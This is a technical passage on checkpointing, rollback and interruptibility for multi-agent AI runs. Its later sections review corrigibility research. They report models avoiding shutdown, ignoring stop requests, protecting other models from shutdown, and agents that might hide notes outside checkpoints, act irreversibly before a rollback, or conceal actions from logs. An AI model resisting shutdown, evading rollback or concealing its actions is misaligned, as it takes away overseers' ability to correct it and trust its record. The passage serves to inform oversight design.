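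Changing what causes A's errors improves the quality of accepted outputs more than giving A more attempts. Suppose the check passes every correct file and one in ten faulty ones. If A gets one attempt in ten right, then out of 100 attempts, 10 correct files and 9 faulty ones would pass on average, so 47% of the accepted files would be faulty. If a better instruction raises A's success rate to nine in ten, 90 correct files and one faulty one would pass on average, so about 1% of the accepted files would be faulty.

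The software should therefore count attempts and report the number with the result. A file that passed on the first attempt deserves more trust than one that passed on the tenth. Like a usage limit, the count has to persist across rollbacks. The rejected files are worth keeping too, because they show whether A is making the same mistake each time.

Limiting the number of attempts reduces the chance that a faulty file gets through, and so does adding a second check that looks for faults in a different way. If two independent checks each catch 90% of faulty outputs, 1% pass both. The chance that at least one of ten faulty attempts gets through then falls from 65% with one check to about 10% with two.

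When A reaches the limit, the overseer should stop the retries and look for the cause. Visual Studio Code suggests asking the agent for the exact action that failed, the first error and options that don't repeat that action. If A still drops the column after a clear instruction to keep it, the overseer could check the clarification from minute 25. The software redelivers that message five minutes after A resumes. If the message contradicts the new instruction, the overseer also has to correct the orchestrator.

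## What checkpoints cost and how often to take them

The subagents in the hypothetical run save their state every 20 minutes. Saving more often would have preserved more of their good work, but every save takes time and storage, and in a run without faults nobody uses the copies. HPC engineers developed a formula for the best interval between saves when the faults are crashes. The best interval changes a good deal when a fault stays hidden until somebody looks for it.

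### The best interval for crashes

Suppose a program saves after every *W* seconds of work, each save takes *C* seconds, and a crash happens every *M* seconds on average. Saving adds *C*/*W* to the running time. A crash comes, on average, halfway between two saves and destroys *W*/2 seconds of work, which adds *W*/(2*M*). The total overhead is therefore about:

*C*/*W* + *W*/(2*M*)

A longer interval means less time spent saving but more work lost in each crash. The total is smallest when the two costs are equal, at:

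*W* = √(2*CM*)

The overhead is then √(2*C*/*M*). J. W. Young published this interval in 1974, and John Daly refined it in 2006 by adding the crash recovery time to *M*. According to *Optimal Checkpointing Period* (2013), both versions hold only when saving and recovery are short compared with *M*, in which case the refinement hardly matters. *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) derives a version that subtracts the recovery time instead. For the supercomputer below, with a ten-minute recovery, adding and subtracting give intervals within 7% of each other.

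| | Supercomputer | Agent sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Time to save (*C*) | 600 seconds | 1 second |
| Mean time between crashes (*M*) | 24 hours | 1 hour (assumed) |
| Best interval (*W*) | 2.8 hours | 85 seconds |
| Overhead | 12% | 2.4% |

On supercomputers, the overhead can become unmanageable. Benoit's lecture slides, *Fault tolerance (2)*, give the example of a machine that takes 20 minutes to save a checkpoint. With one failure a day, it wastes 17% of its time. With ten times as many failures it wastes 53%, and with a hundred times as many it makes no progress. Agent sandboxes are far from that point because they have much less to save.

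The exact interval isn't critical. An agent that saves half as often as it should has an overhead of 2.9% instead of 2.4%, and its developer would have to misjudge *M* by a factor of four to be that far off. This tolerance is useful because many agents can save only between turns. Inspect, for example, never interrupts a tool call to save, so a checkpoint due during a ten-minute command has to wait until the command ends. *A survey on checkpointing strategies* (Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues, 2024) calculates that a scientific program that ideally saves every two hours, but whose opportunities to save come 20 minutes apart, keeps 99% of the best possible efficiency.

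### The best interval for silent faults

An overhead of 2.4% makes checkpoints look almost free, but it assumes that the fault announces itself. Suppose instead that a person or a checking model reviews the agent's work at the end of each interval, which takes *V* seconds, and the software saves a checkpoint only if the review finds nothing wrong. A fault now costs the whole interval instead of half of it, because the agent carries on until the review. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues derive the overhead for this case:

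(*V* + *C*)/*W* + *W*/*M*

The overhead is smallest when the interval is *W* = √((*V* + *C*)*M*), where it equals 2√((*V* + *C*)/*M*). For the agent sandbox with a one-minute review and one silent fault an hour, the best interval is 7.8 minutes and the overhead is 26%.

Almost all of that overhead comes from the review and the work lost before it. If saving took no time, the overhead would still be 25.8%. If the review took 10 seconds instead of 60, it would fall to 11%. Developers who want to reduce the overhead of rollback for overseers should therefore prioritize faster reviews over faster saves.

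In *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013) examined schedules in which checks and saves don't always happen together. When a check takes much less time than a save, it is worth checking several times between saves. According to Bautista-Gomez and colleagues, two extra checks per interval are worthwhile if each takes at most a third as long as a save. A program that compares columns in two files could meet that condition.

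A review by a model usually takes longer than a save, which suggests saving several times per review. When a review finds a fault, the overseer has to work out which unreviewed checkpoints are clean. Aupy and colleagues found that saving more often than checking helped little. With 6-second saves and 100-second checks, one check for every three saves was best, but the checks still accounted for most of the wasted time. For the agent sandbox, one extra save halfway between reviews reduces the overhead from 26% to about 24%, including the time to review that extra checkpoint after a fault.

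Letting the agent continue while a monitor reviews its previous interval would help more. If both the interval and the review last 60 seconds, a fault wastes two minutes of work, and the overhead in the agent's time is only about 5%. However, the monitor then runs for as many hours as the agent does, so this saves time but uses a lot of tokens. The software also has to hold the agent's emails and payments from each interval until the monitor has reviewed it.

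### Assumptions that fail for agents

The formulas assume that faults occur at random and at a constant rate. But agents' mistakes tend to come early, as Zhao and colleagues found with coding agents. Some computer hardware also fails more often at the start, and Bautista-Gomez and colleagues note that evenly spaced checkpoints are not optimal for such hardware. The intervals should therefore become longer as the run goes on. For an agent, this would mean reviewing the plan within minutes and reviewing later work less often.

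They also assume that repeated work is no more likely to fail than new work. This is reasonable when a flipped bit caused the failure, but not when an agent misunderstood its instructions.

The silent-fault formula also assumes that a review catches every fault. If a review catches only half of them, a checkpoint that passed may still contain a fault, so the overseer needs older ones to fall back on. Imperfect checks are still useful, but the best spacing between them is no longer even. Choosing the best combination of checks is also computationally hard, although favouring those with the most accuracy for the resources they use works well in practice.

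Finally, choosing an interval this way requires knowing *M*, which few people running agents do. The survey suggests starting with a guess, then shortening the interval after an early fault and lengthening it after a quiet period. It also describes adjusting the interval until the total time spent saving equals the total time spent redoing lost work, because the two are equal at the best interval. The silent-fault formula has the same property, so an overseer could compare the time spent on reviews and saves with the time agents spend redoing work. If redoing work takes longer, reviews should be more frequent.

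### How many versions to keep

To recover from silent faults, the run has to keep checkpoints for longer than the detection delay. If every fault took exactly 45 minutes to find, as in the hypothetical run, four checkpoints at 20-minute intervals would always be enough.

Real delays vary. Aupy and colleagues calculate the risk for delays that follow an exponential distribution, in which short delays are common and very long ones are rare but possible. If the mean delay is *D* and the run keeps the latest *k* checkpoints, taken *T* apart, the chance that a fault is older than all of them is at most:

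e^(−(*k* − 1)*T*/*D*)

With a mean delay of 45 minutes, this gives the following upper limits on the risk for each fault:

| Checkpoints kept | Saving every 20 minutes | Saving every 85 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 41% | 94% |
| 12 | 0.8% | 71% |
| 148 | Practically zero | 1% |

An agent that saves more often without keeping more checkpoints is less protected against silent faults. Aupy and colleagues found this effect in a simulated supercomputer that kept three checkpoints during ten days of work. When each save took ten minutes, the best interval between saves was about 100 minutes, and the risk of losing every clean checkpoint was about 1 in 2,600. When each save took one minute, the best interval fell to less than 35 minutes and the risk rose to one half. Making the run safe again with three checkpoints required an interval of 111 minutes, which raised the waste from just under 10%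 to 15%.

Keeping 148 full copies of every agent would be wasteful too. The software could keep all recent checkpoints and thin out the older ones, for example by leaving gaps that roughly double with age. Fewer than 20 would then cover the same three and a half hours. If the fault were old, the agent would have to go back further than necessary but would not have to start again. Aupy and colleagues mention keeping some older checkpoints as a topic for future research.

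A longer delay in detecting faults doesn't change how often to save. Aupy and colleagues proved this, correcting an earlier paper that had concluded otherwise. The delay adds the same amount of time to every fault whatever the interval between checkpoints, much as a longer repair would. In their model, a mean delay of 45 minutes with one fault an hour makes the run take 75% longer, even with every checkpoint available.

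### What saving costs in practice

The one-second save assumed above is realistic for a full copy of a sandbox. In *DeltaBox*, Dong and colleagues measured several systems on recorded attempts to repair software, in which the agent searched through many possible repairs and went back to an earlier state about 28 times per run.

| System | Time to save | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 10.8 ms, while the agent waits for the model | 1.9 ms |
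| E2B, run on the researchers' own server | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| CubeSandbox, a similar system from Tencent | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| Copying the files and replaying earlier actions | 313 ms, once per run | 14.2 s |

Copying files took only 4% of the 14.2 seconds. Restarting the agent program, reloading its data and repeating its earlier actions took the rest. A customer of a cloud service may also wait longer than the researchers did. *Runtime Checkpoint Control* reports a single test on E2B in June 2026 in which saving took 1.5 seconds and restoring took 2.3 seconds, measured from the user's side.

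DeltaBox is fast because little changes from one step to the next. In these runs, an average step changed 12.2% of the agent program's memory and about 0.005% of its files. DeltaBox stores files in layers. To save them, it freezes the current layer and adds an empty one on top for later changes. To restore them, it switches back to the older layers. To checkpoint the memory, it makes a paused duplicate of the running program that shares all unchanged memory with the original. To restore the memory, it makes a running copy of that duplicate. It also writes the memory to disk in the background, and a restore from disk takes 9.3 ms.

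The two virtual-machine systems spent more than 40% of their running time on saving and restoring, compared with 1% to 2% for DeltaBox. An overseer would notice a smaller difference, because overseers restore runs far less often than a search does. Even a 14-second restore hardly matters after half an hour of looking for a fault. The greater benefit of DeltaBox for an overseer is that the agent does not have to stop for each save.

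DeltaBox restores the agent's program and the files of its task, but not files elsewhere in the virtual machine. Without a limit on the paused duplicates, memory use grew to 4.7 times its starting level within 28 checkpoints. DeltaBox can therefore drop duplicates and rely on the copies on disk, skip saving after steps that only read files, and delete checkpoints that the search can no longer choose. Deleting checkpoints doesn't suit an overseer, who may need to return to any point.

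### Saving only when something has changed

Crab, the system that monitors what each turn changes, reduces the number of saves instead. Wu and colleagues found that up to 87% of turns left nothing new to save, because the agent had only read files or run commands without lasting effects. Most of the other turns needed only a quick save of the files. Half of all saves took 0.1 seconds or less, and 99% took no more than a second. The researchers also labelled 2,063 turns by hand and found that Crab had missed no changes.

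Crab also saves while the agent waits for the model's next reply, so the agent pauses only if the save takes longer than the reply. The table shows how long typical command-line tasks took when Claude Code ran in many sandboxes on one machine. Each task included one crash, except in the top row.

| Method | 16 sandboxes | 64 sandboxes | 96 sandboxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No crash and no saving | 107 s | 111 s | 126 s |
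| Crab | 108 s | 111 s | 127 s |
| Restart after the crash | 160 s | 169 s | 201 s |
| Save everything after every turn | 107 s | 340 s | 476 s |

Saving everything caused no noticeable slowdown with 16 sandboxes. With 96, the sandboxes competed for the same disks and the tasks took almost four times as long, which was much worse than restarting. These tasks lasted only a few minutes, so they don't show how overhead builds up over days. In Guo and colleagues' tests of Planarian, managing state added a similar overhead of 1% to 3%.

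### Incremental and multi-level checkpoints

DeltaBox and Crab use incremental checkpointing, a technique from high-performance computing in which each save stores only what has changed since the previous one. This works well for agents because they usually edit a few files out of thousands, though less well when an agent trains a model and rewrites several large files each time. For those cases, Inspect can store a complete compressed archive at every save instead.

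Restoring an incremental copy may require all the copies before it, so the software cannot simply delete old ones, and a damaged copy can make later ones unusable. Restoring also becomes slower as the chain of copies grows. DeltaBox merges copies in the background to keep the chain short.

One failed save can cause later ones to fail. By default, Inspect rejects any save that would transfer more than 4 GiB out of a sandbox. Unsaved changes accumulate, so the next incremental save may also be too large. Inspect logs a warning but lets the agent continue unless the user has set a limit on failed saves. An overseer who relies on checkpoints should set this limit, using the options UK AISI describes, or the run may have no recent checkpoint.

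Multi-level checkpointing combines quick saves that protect against common faults with slower ones that protect against rare faults. A supercomputer may keep frequent checkpoints in memory and occasionally write one to remote disks, in case a whole computer fails. Suppose an agent's program crashes once an hour and a save on the same machine takes 0.1 seconds, while the machine itself fails once a day and a save to separate storage takes 10 seconds. If every save went to separate storage, the overhead would be about 7.6%. Under Bautista-Gomez and colleagues' two-level formula, the agent would make a quick save every 27 seconds and a slow one every 22 minutes, reducing the overhead to 2.3%.

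DeltaBox already keeps two levels of checkpoints, with paused duplicates in memory and incremental copies on disk. For silent faults, an overseer could add a level based on review. The agent would save automatically every minute or two and keep those checkpoints for a few hours. When someone carefully reviewed the work, the software would mark the checkpoint of that work and keep it until the end of the project. The frequent checkpoints would limit the loss when someone finds a fault quickly, and the reviewed ones would be a fallback for faults found later.

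### Many agents at once

Young's formula models the whole computation as a single machine. It gives too few checkpoints when an orchestrator runs many independent subagents and has to wait for the slowest. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues give an example with 300 parallel tasks of ten hours each. Each task has a 0.5% chance of failing, and each save takes six minutes. The formula gives an interval of 20 hours, so no task would save before it finished. A single task would take 10.4 hours on average, but there is a 78% chance that at least one of the 300 fails, and the group takes more than 14 hours on average. With four extra saves per task, each task takes slightly longer, but the group finishes in less than 12.75 hours.

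Saving many agents at the same moment slows each save, because the agents share storage. If two programs of the same size save together, each takes twice as long. Wu and colleagues found that 64 simultaneous saves of 1 GB of memory took 47 seconds. At that rate, a coordinated checkpoint of 100 such sandboxes on one machine would take more than a minute.

HPC systems can let programs take turns saving, and Crab gives priority to any save that is already holding up an agent. Neither approach by itself produces a consistent set of states. To get one, each agent could freeze its state in memory when the signal or marker arrives, as DeltaBox does, and keep working while the machine writes the frozen copies to disk one after another. The joint checkpoint would survive a machine failure only once the last copy was on disk, but the agents would barely pause.

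### Storage, tokens and privacy

An overseer who keeps many versions needs a lot of storage. Keeping 148 full copies of 1 GB for each of 1,000 subagents would take 148 TB. If each save stored only the 12% of memory that changed in an average DeltaBox step, the total would be about 19 TB. Much of this could be deleted after a few hours, but some systems delete too early. Inspect removes all checkpoints when an evaluation finishes successfully, unless the user tells it to keep them, so someone who finds a fault the next day would have no checkpoint to restore.

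Restoring an agent also means processing its context again if the provider no longer has the cached computation. This is a small amount of work for one agent, but restoring 1,000 subagents with 200,000 tokens of context each means processing 200 million tokens.

The tokens spent repeating lost work usually matter more. In the hypothetical run, the rollback loses 125 agent-minutes of work, compared with 240 for a full restart. If each subagent writes 1,000 tokens a minute, repeating that work at Fable 5.2's output price costs $5.00 after the rollback and $9.60 after the restart. The difference is trivial with three subagents, but it would matter in a run with a thousand.

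Without rollback, an agent may use many tokens undoing its own mistakes. Wu and colleagues examined a run in which the agent had to start a virtual machine and used half of its tokens and almost a third of its time this way, partly because a program would not stop. They estimate that rollback would have cut the run from 434 to 307 seconds. In a second run, where the agent sorted documents, cleaning up took 36% of the tokens, but rollback would have saved only 3% of the time. Both time savings are estimates from a single recording of each task, since no agent repeated the tasks with rollback.

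Checkpoints also save tokens when an overseer forks several copies to study a fault. In Wu and colleagues' tests on training runs, starting new branches from a saved point instead of from the beginning reduced token use by 40% with one extra branch and by 64% with five.

Every stored version is also another copy of whatever the agent was working on. If the client in the hypothetical run asks for its data to be deleted, somebody has to remove it from the workspace and from every checkpoint of A and B, which may not be possible right away. Crabbox, a tool for running commands on rented cloud machines, warns its users that checkpoints can contain passwords and access keys. Cloudflare holds some of the snapshots Crabbox creates, and users can't delete them. These snapshots expire 30 days after they were created or last restored, so Crabbox advises replacing any key they may contain.

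Encryption reduces the risk from stolen copies. Inspect encrypts its incremental backups but not its full archives. An overseer who expects to find faults late still has to keep sensitive data for longer, and should weigh this when deciding how many versions to keep.

### When a restart is cheaper

Restarting makes more sense than checkpointing when the task is shorter than the best interval between checkpoints. For crashes in an agent sandbox, this applies only to tasks of a minute or two. For silent faults, the best interval depends on how long the review takes. If a person needs 15 minutes to review the work and a fault occurs once every ten hours, the best interval is about 95 minutes. For an hour-long task, it therefore takes less time on average to review the result once at the end and start again if it is wrong.

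A restart also loses little when the fault came early. In the larger of Wang and colleagues' collections, the fault typically entered 18% of the way through the run. For a single agent, rolling back to just before that point saves less than a fifth of the run compared with restarting. The case for rollback is stronger when other subagents have done a lot of work that the fault didn't affect.

The time a rollback takes includes the search for a restore point. In the hypothetical run, the corrected email can go out 38 minutes after a rollback or 75 minutes after a restart. If the overseer needs more than 37 extra minutes to trace the fault and choose the checkpoints, restarting is faster. Restarting still requires the overseer to know enough about the cause to change the instructions, but finding that out can take much less time. For example, an overseer who sees that a column is missing can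 tell A to keep every column without knowing when A dropped it.

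## How rollback differs from interruptibility

Before an overseer can return A to minute 20, somebody has to stop it. Software can normally do that by ending the agent's loop, whatever the agent is doing. AI safety researchers also ask whether the agent would accept the stop or would resist it and learn to avoid the next one. An agent that neither resists nor learns to avoid being halted is interruptible. Yudkowsky, in *Interruptibility*, treats this as one part of corrigibility, the larger problem of building an advanced agent that lets its creators correct what they see as their mistakes.

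Interruptibility concerns how an agent behaves toward its overseer, while rollback concerns the state of a run, and a run can have either one without the other.

### Interruptions that do not bias learning

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In the paper's example, a warehouse robot can sort boxes indoors or earn more reward by carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person has to shut it down and carry it in. These interruptions lower the average reward for going out, so the robot has more reason to stay indoors, although nobody meant to teach it that.

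In another example from the paper, an agent can earn 1 point per step on a route where a person may interrupt it, or 0.9 points per step on a route where nobody can. Each step counts half as much as the one before. Without interruptions, the first route is worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 points and the second is worth 1.8. If the person interrupts the second step at least half the time, and the agent earns nothing for that step when interrupted, the first route is worth at most 1.75. An agent that counts interruptions as part of its task will then choose the route where nobody can interrupt it.

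Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, however many interruptions it has had, it eventually learns to act as well as possible on the assumption that no more will come. They treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour rather than an event in its surroundings. The designers specify what triggers the interruption and what the agent does during it. Constant interruptions could keep the agent from exploring, so early in training it has to ignore some of them, which is awkward for overseers. The chance that it obeys rises toward 100% over time.

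Whether an agent meets the definition depends on how it learns. Two standard algorithms estimate the value of an action from the reward *r* plus the value of what comes next, reduced by a factor *γ*:

- Q-learning uses *r* + *γ* × (value of the best next action).
- Sarsa uses *r* + *γ* × (value of the next action the agent actually takes).

During an interruption, the agent's next action is forced. Sarsa includes that action in its value estimates, so it learns to avoid situations where interruptions happen. Q-learning leaves the forced action out and meets the definition of safe interruptibility. Sarsa also meets it if changed slightly to use an action the agent would have chosen itself. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy search, which adjusts behaviour directly instead of estimating values, can be made to meet it too. Developers commonly train language models with methods of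 that kind, so the proofs don't show whether today's agents meet the definition.

The theory also concerns agents that learn as they go. A language model's weights stay fixed during a run, so an interruption can influence A's later behaviour only through its context or through files and notes. Rolling back to a point before the interruption removes it from the context. If the developer later trains a new model on records of interrupted runs, the original problem returns because the interruptions can affect what that model learns.

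### Interrupting one of several learners

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) shows that several agents can go wrong together even if each uses a safely interruptible algorithm. In its example, one self-driving car follows another on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. But when Bob's car is close behind, Adam doesn't dare to brake, though he still has full control of his car. Bob's car learns to follow too closely because that lets it drive faster.

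The definition of safe interruptibility from El Mhamdi and colleagues requires that agents keep exploring and that interruptions do not change what they learn from a given situation and set of actions. Q-learning agents meet this definition if they can see each other's actions, but not if they see only their own. For example, suppose two agents earn a point whenever they choose the same action, and a person keeps forcing one of them to choose differently. The other agent then earns fewer points for its own action and cannot tell why. The remedy is to tell every agent when any of them has been interrupted, and to have them all ignore that step when they learn. Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting interrupted steps can itself introduce a bias, but El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that it doesn't under their model of interruptions.

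Subagents in a language-model run also need a signal when one of them is halted, even though they are not learning in this sense. If the overseer halts A without telling the other agents, B waits for a file that will never arrive, and the orchestrator may give A's task, with the same faulty instructions, to a new subagent.

### Why an agent might resist

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction, does not deceive its programmers, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it and any agents it creates. By that standard, an orchestrator that stops on request but leaves its subagents running is not corrigible.

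Soares and colleagues examine an agent that maximises a score and has a shutdown button. Suppose it earns 10 points for finishing its task and 2 for shutting down when someone presses the button. If it expects a 50% chance of a press, its average score is 6. Cutting that chance to 10% would raise the average to 9.2, so the agent has a reason to prevent the press. If shutting down earned 20 points, it would have a reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by alarming its programmers. Setting both rewards to 10 removes both incentives in this simple case, but Soares and colleagues found no scoring rule that met all their requirements. A decade later, *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) still reported little progress on goals that are both useful and corrigible.

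*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that has a reason not to disable its off switch. The agent's goal is to satisfy a person's preferences, but it is unsure what they are. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the person decide. Suppose it estimates an 80% chance that sending an email would gain the person 10 points and a 20% chance that it would lose them 20. Sending the email immediately is worth 4 points on average. Asking first is worth 8 if the person always judges correctly, because the harmful email is never sent. If the person decides by coin flip, asking is worth only 2, so the agent does better by sending the email without asking. An agent that is certain the email is good gains nothing by asking, and does worse if the person might wrongly reject it.

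Later papers apply the same central idea under weaker assumptions. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) find that even when the person's judgement is limited, the agent leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about the person's preferences. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the choice between acting and asking to many steps.

Soares and colleagues doubt that uncertainty is enough to make an agent accept being stopped. An agent programmed to maximise people's inner satisfaction may be unsure which drugs produce the most satisfaction and still resist anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people, because it isn't uncertain about whether satisfaction is the right goal.

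These arguments are about idealised agents. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that a real agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and that some of them may conflict with staying switched on. How an agent weighs them is partly an empirical question.

### Whether language models accept a stop

In what Thorstad considers the most comprehensive study so far, Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems and announced a shutdown partway through. The three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) avoided shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. An explicit instruction to comply reduced the rate to 2% or less for the two OpenAI models, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else, Grok 4's rate fell to 2%. A team at Google DeepMind then found that clearer instructions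 eliminated shutdown avoidance in the three models it tested.

Thorstad concludes that this is weak evidence about catastrophic risk. The evidence comes from a single task in which continuing harmed nobody, and one model caused most of the trouble that persisted. The practical lesson for overseers of ordinary runs is that an agent told to finish a task may put finishing first unless its instructions give stopping higher priority.

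*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models by inserting a request to stop into recorded runs at different points, 63,000 times in all. The agents could check whether the request came from an authorised operator. A smaller test left out that check, and another used a fake request hidden in the data the agent was reading. The table gives the results for command-line tasks.

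| Model | Did not stop, check available | Did not stop, no check | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5 ignored many stop requests it couldn't verify and obeyed every one it could verify, which is probably what an overseer would want. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always stopped, so almost anybody could have stopped it. Overseers should therefore sign their stop requests and any instructions that follow a rollback.

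When models failed to stop on the command-line and software-repair tasks, they usually kept working without refusing or asking for a delay. An overseer who waits for a refusal would miss most of these cases. It is safer for the software to cut off the agent's tools when the stop request goes out.

In the third set of tests, which used recordings of real developers' work, 61% of the failures to stop came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine. The agents often said that the task came first or was nearly finished. Kimi K3, for example, postponed one shutdown, saying that it had completed a repair but not yet submitted it. The reasons an agent gives may not be what caused its behaviour. If those reasons are the cause, checkpoints could make stopping easier, because an agent that knows its work is saved loses little by halting. Biyani and colleagues didn't test this, but it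 would be simple to add to their method.

The tests cover only software tasks, and they measure only how an agent responds to a request that has already arrived. So an agent that had talked its operator out of making the request would have counted as fully compliant.

In a multi-agent run, one agent may not help to stop another. In April, Fortune (2026) reported on University of California research in which models acted to protect other models from shutdown, more often when they knew that other models existed in the scenario. So an overseer who wants to stop an agent should have the software do it instead of relying on the orchestrator to pass on the order.

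### Stopping, pausing and rolling back

Khan treats saving, interrupting and resuming as separate operations, each with its own ways to fail. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists six ways to intervene: pausing the run, escalating to a person, narrowing the agent's permissions, modifying an action, deferring an action and rolling back. The table compares pausing and rolling back with stopping the agent.

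| | Stop | Pause for input | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software must have saved | Nothing, unless someone wants to continue later | The state at the pause, the open question, and whether anyone has used the answer | A clean earlier checkpoint, matching checkpoints of other affected agents, and a record of external actions |
| What it undoes | Nothing | Nothing | Changes inside the recovery boundary since the checkpoint |
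| What happens to other agents | They keep running and may wait for output that never comes | They keep running and may have to wait for the answer | Those that used the discarded work go back too or need correcting |
| What it asks of the agent | To comply, if the stop is only a request; nothing, if software ends the process | To follow the answer, and to ask at the right time if the pause is its own choice | Nothing during the restore; to follow the correction afterward |

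A pause has a weakness of its own, since several processes that answer the same approval can each trigger the approved action.

Rollback depends on a working stop. If the software restores A to minute 20 while the original A is still running, two agents write to the same workspace, and the one with the false belief may overwrite the other's file. Tool calls that are still under way are just as troublesome. If C asked the email service to send its message a second before the restore, the message goes out anyway. In their work on when a restore is safe, Zheng and colleagues note that sending a request later cannot undo the decision to authorise it. The overseer should therefore proceed in this order:

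1. Block new external actions by every agent that may have to go back.
2. Stop those agents.
3. Cancel their unfinished calls or wait for them to end, and record how each one turned out.
4. Restore the checkpoints.

Stopping an agent doesn't require rollback, but it can leave work half done. If an agent is stopped after deleting the old version of a file but before writing the new one, neither version exists. Visual Studio Code lets users interrupt an agent in two ways: they can let the current tool call finish before the agent reads the correction, or cancel the request immediately. Its guide recommends the first when the agent is doing something safe but wrong, and the second when the next action could do damage. A checkpoint makes an immediate stop less risky because the overseer can return to the last complete state.

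### Three cases

Suppose a fourth subagent, D, has been looking for background articles, has found enough, and keeps repeating the same search. It has changed no files and sent nothing. The orchestrator only needs to stop D and can use what D has already reported. A rollback would throw away good results or repeat the loop.

Now suppose the overseer notices A's mistake at minute 39, just after A has written its cleaned file. Stopping A prevents further damage but leaves the faulty file in the workspace, where B will read it at minute 55. The overseer could delete the file, but A's context would still record the cleaning as finished. Rolling A back to minute 20 fixes both the workspace and A's context. It loses 19 minutes of A's work, but B and C can keep working.

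In the last case, the client reads C's email at minute 76 and cancels a product line because of the wrong figures. Stopping C at minute 80 is too late, and restoring all three subagents doesn't undo the client's decision. Restoring a checkpoint also doesn't help when the fault is in the model's weights. If training has left a model inclined to hide its mistakes, it will still have that inclination when it resumes from any checkpoint of the run. The overseer then has to use another model or limit what this one can do.

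### Incentives that rollback could create

A version of the shutdown argument applies to rollback. An agent that cares about results and expects the overseer to roll it back has a reason to favour results that the rollback won't undo. Suppose a purchasing agent values a payment at 10 points if it pays now, or at 11 if it first spends an hour checking the invoice. It expects a 20% chance that the overseer will roll it back during that hour and rule the payment out. Waiting is worth 8.8 points on average, so the agent pays at once. By the same reasoning, it might keep notes outside the recovery boundary so that a restored copy could pick up where it left off. If going back gave it extra attempts at a test, it might even seek a rollback, much as the agent whose shutdown button carries too large a reward seeks to be shut down.

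The evidence for this argument is indirect. The shutdown studies show that some models put an unfinished task ahead of a request to stop, but they did not involve rollback or show agents planning ahead for it. An agent that wants only what its overseer would approve has no such incentive, since it would welcome the correction. Researchers could test the argument by giving agents the same tasks, telling only some of them that overseers sometimes roll back runs, and comparing how early the agents take irreversible steps.

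One reply to the worry that agents will learn within a run to avoid rollback is that a restored agent need not know it was rolled back. Its context is the one from minute 20, with no record of the fault or the restore, so it can't react to the rollback or learn from it. An ordinary interruption, by contrast, can stay in the context for the rest of the run. The reply is weaker when the overseer adds a note about the failed attempt, as AgentRewind does. The agent may also infer the rollback from evidence, such as a client's answer to an email that isn't in its context.

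The reply fails if the agent anticipates rollbacks. An agent can expect them because its instructions mention them or because it met them in training, and restoring it to minute 20 also restores what it expected then. It helps to remove any advantage of acting before a rollback. If the software holds payments and messages until someone has checked them, the agent gains nothing by paying sooner. If agents can write only to places that the checkpoint covers or that the overseer inspects before a restore, hidden notes don't survive the restore.

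Rollback could also make people less careful. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that if undoing an agent's actions becomes easy, developers may put less effort into oversight and users may watch their agents less closely. Whoever runs the rollback system would then have to deal with the consequences. Such carelessness seems at least as likely as scheming by the agent, because it only requires people to avoid extra work.

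### Who may restore a run

AgentRewind lets an agent restore its own context and files, which is reasonable while nothing has left the workspace. Once other agents or outside services are involved, the overseer should decide whether to restore, and the agent should only be able to request it. An agent that can restore itself could discard the evidence of a mistake or regain permissions the overseer has withdrawn. Ding and colleagues argue that a rollback must never widen an agent's authority. Tallam's architecture applies a similar rule to delegation, so a subagent can never have more authority than the agent that gave it the task. An orchestrator without the right to restore a run therefore can't give that right to a subagent.

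People can also misuse the right to roll back an agent. Zheng and colleagues' work on ACRFence includes an insider who rewinds an agent to reuse an old approval for something else. A second person should have to agree to any rollback that would go back past an approval or a payment.

All of this relies on a record of what the agents did and who restored what. The restored agent can't supply one because it has no memory of anything after the checkpoint, and an agent could also omit actions to conceal them. Zheng and colleagues therefore treat the agent as untrusted and have separate software keep a record that the agent cannot modify. Tallam would also make the record tamper-evident, so that any later changes are detectable. The record should include who ordered each restore, why, and which checkpoint they used. The software should also keep the discarded branch, since it may be the only remaining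 evidence of what A did at minute 35.
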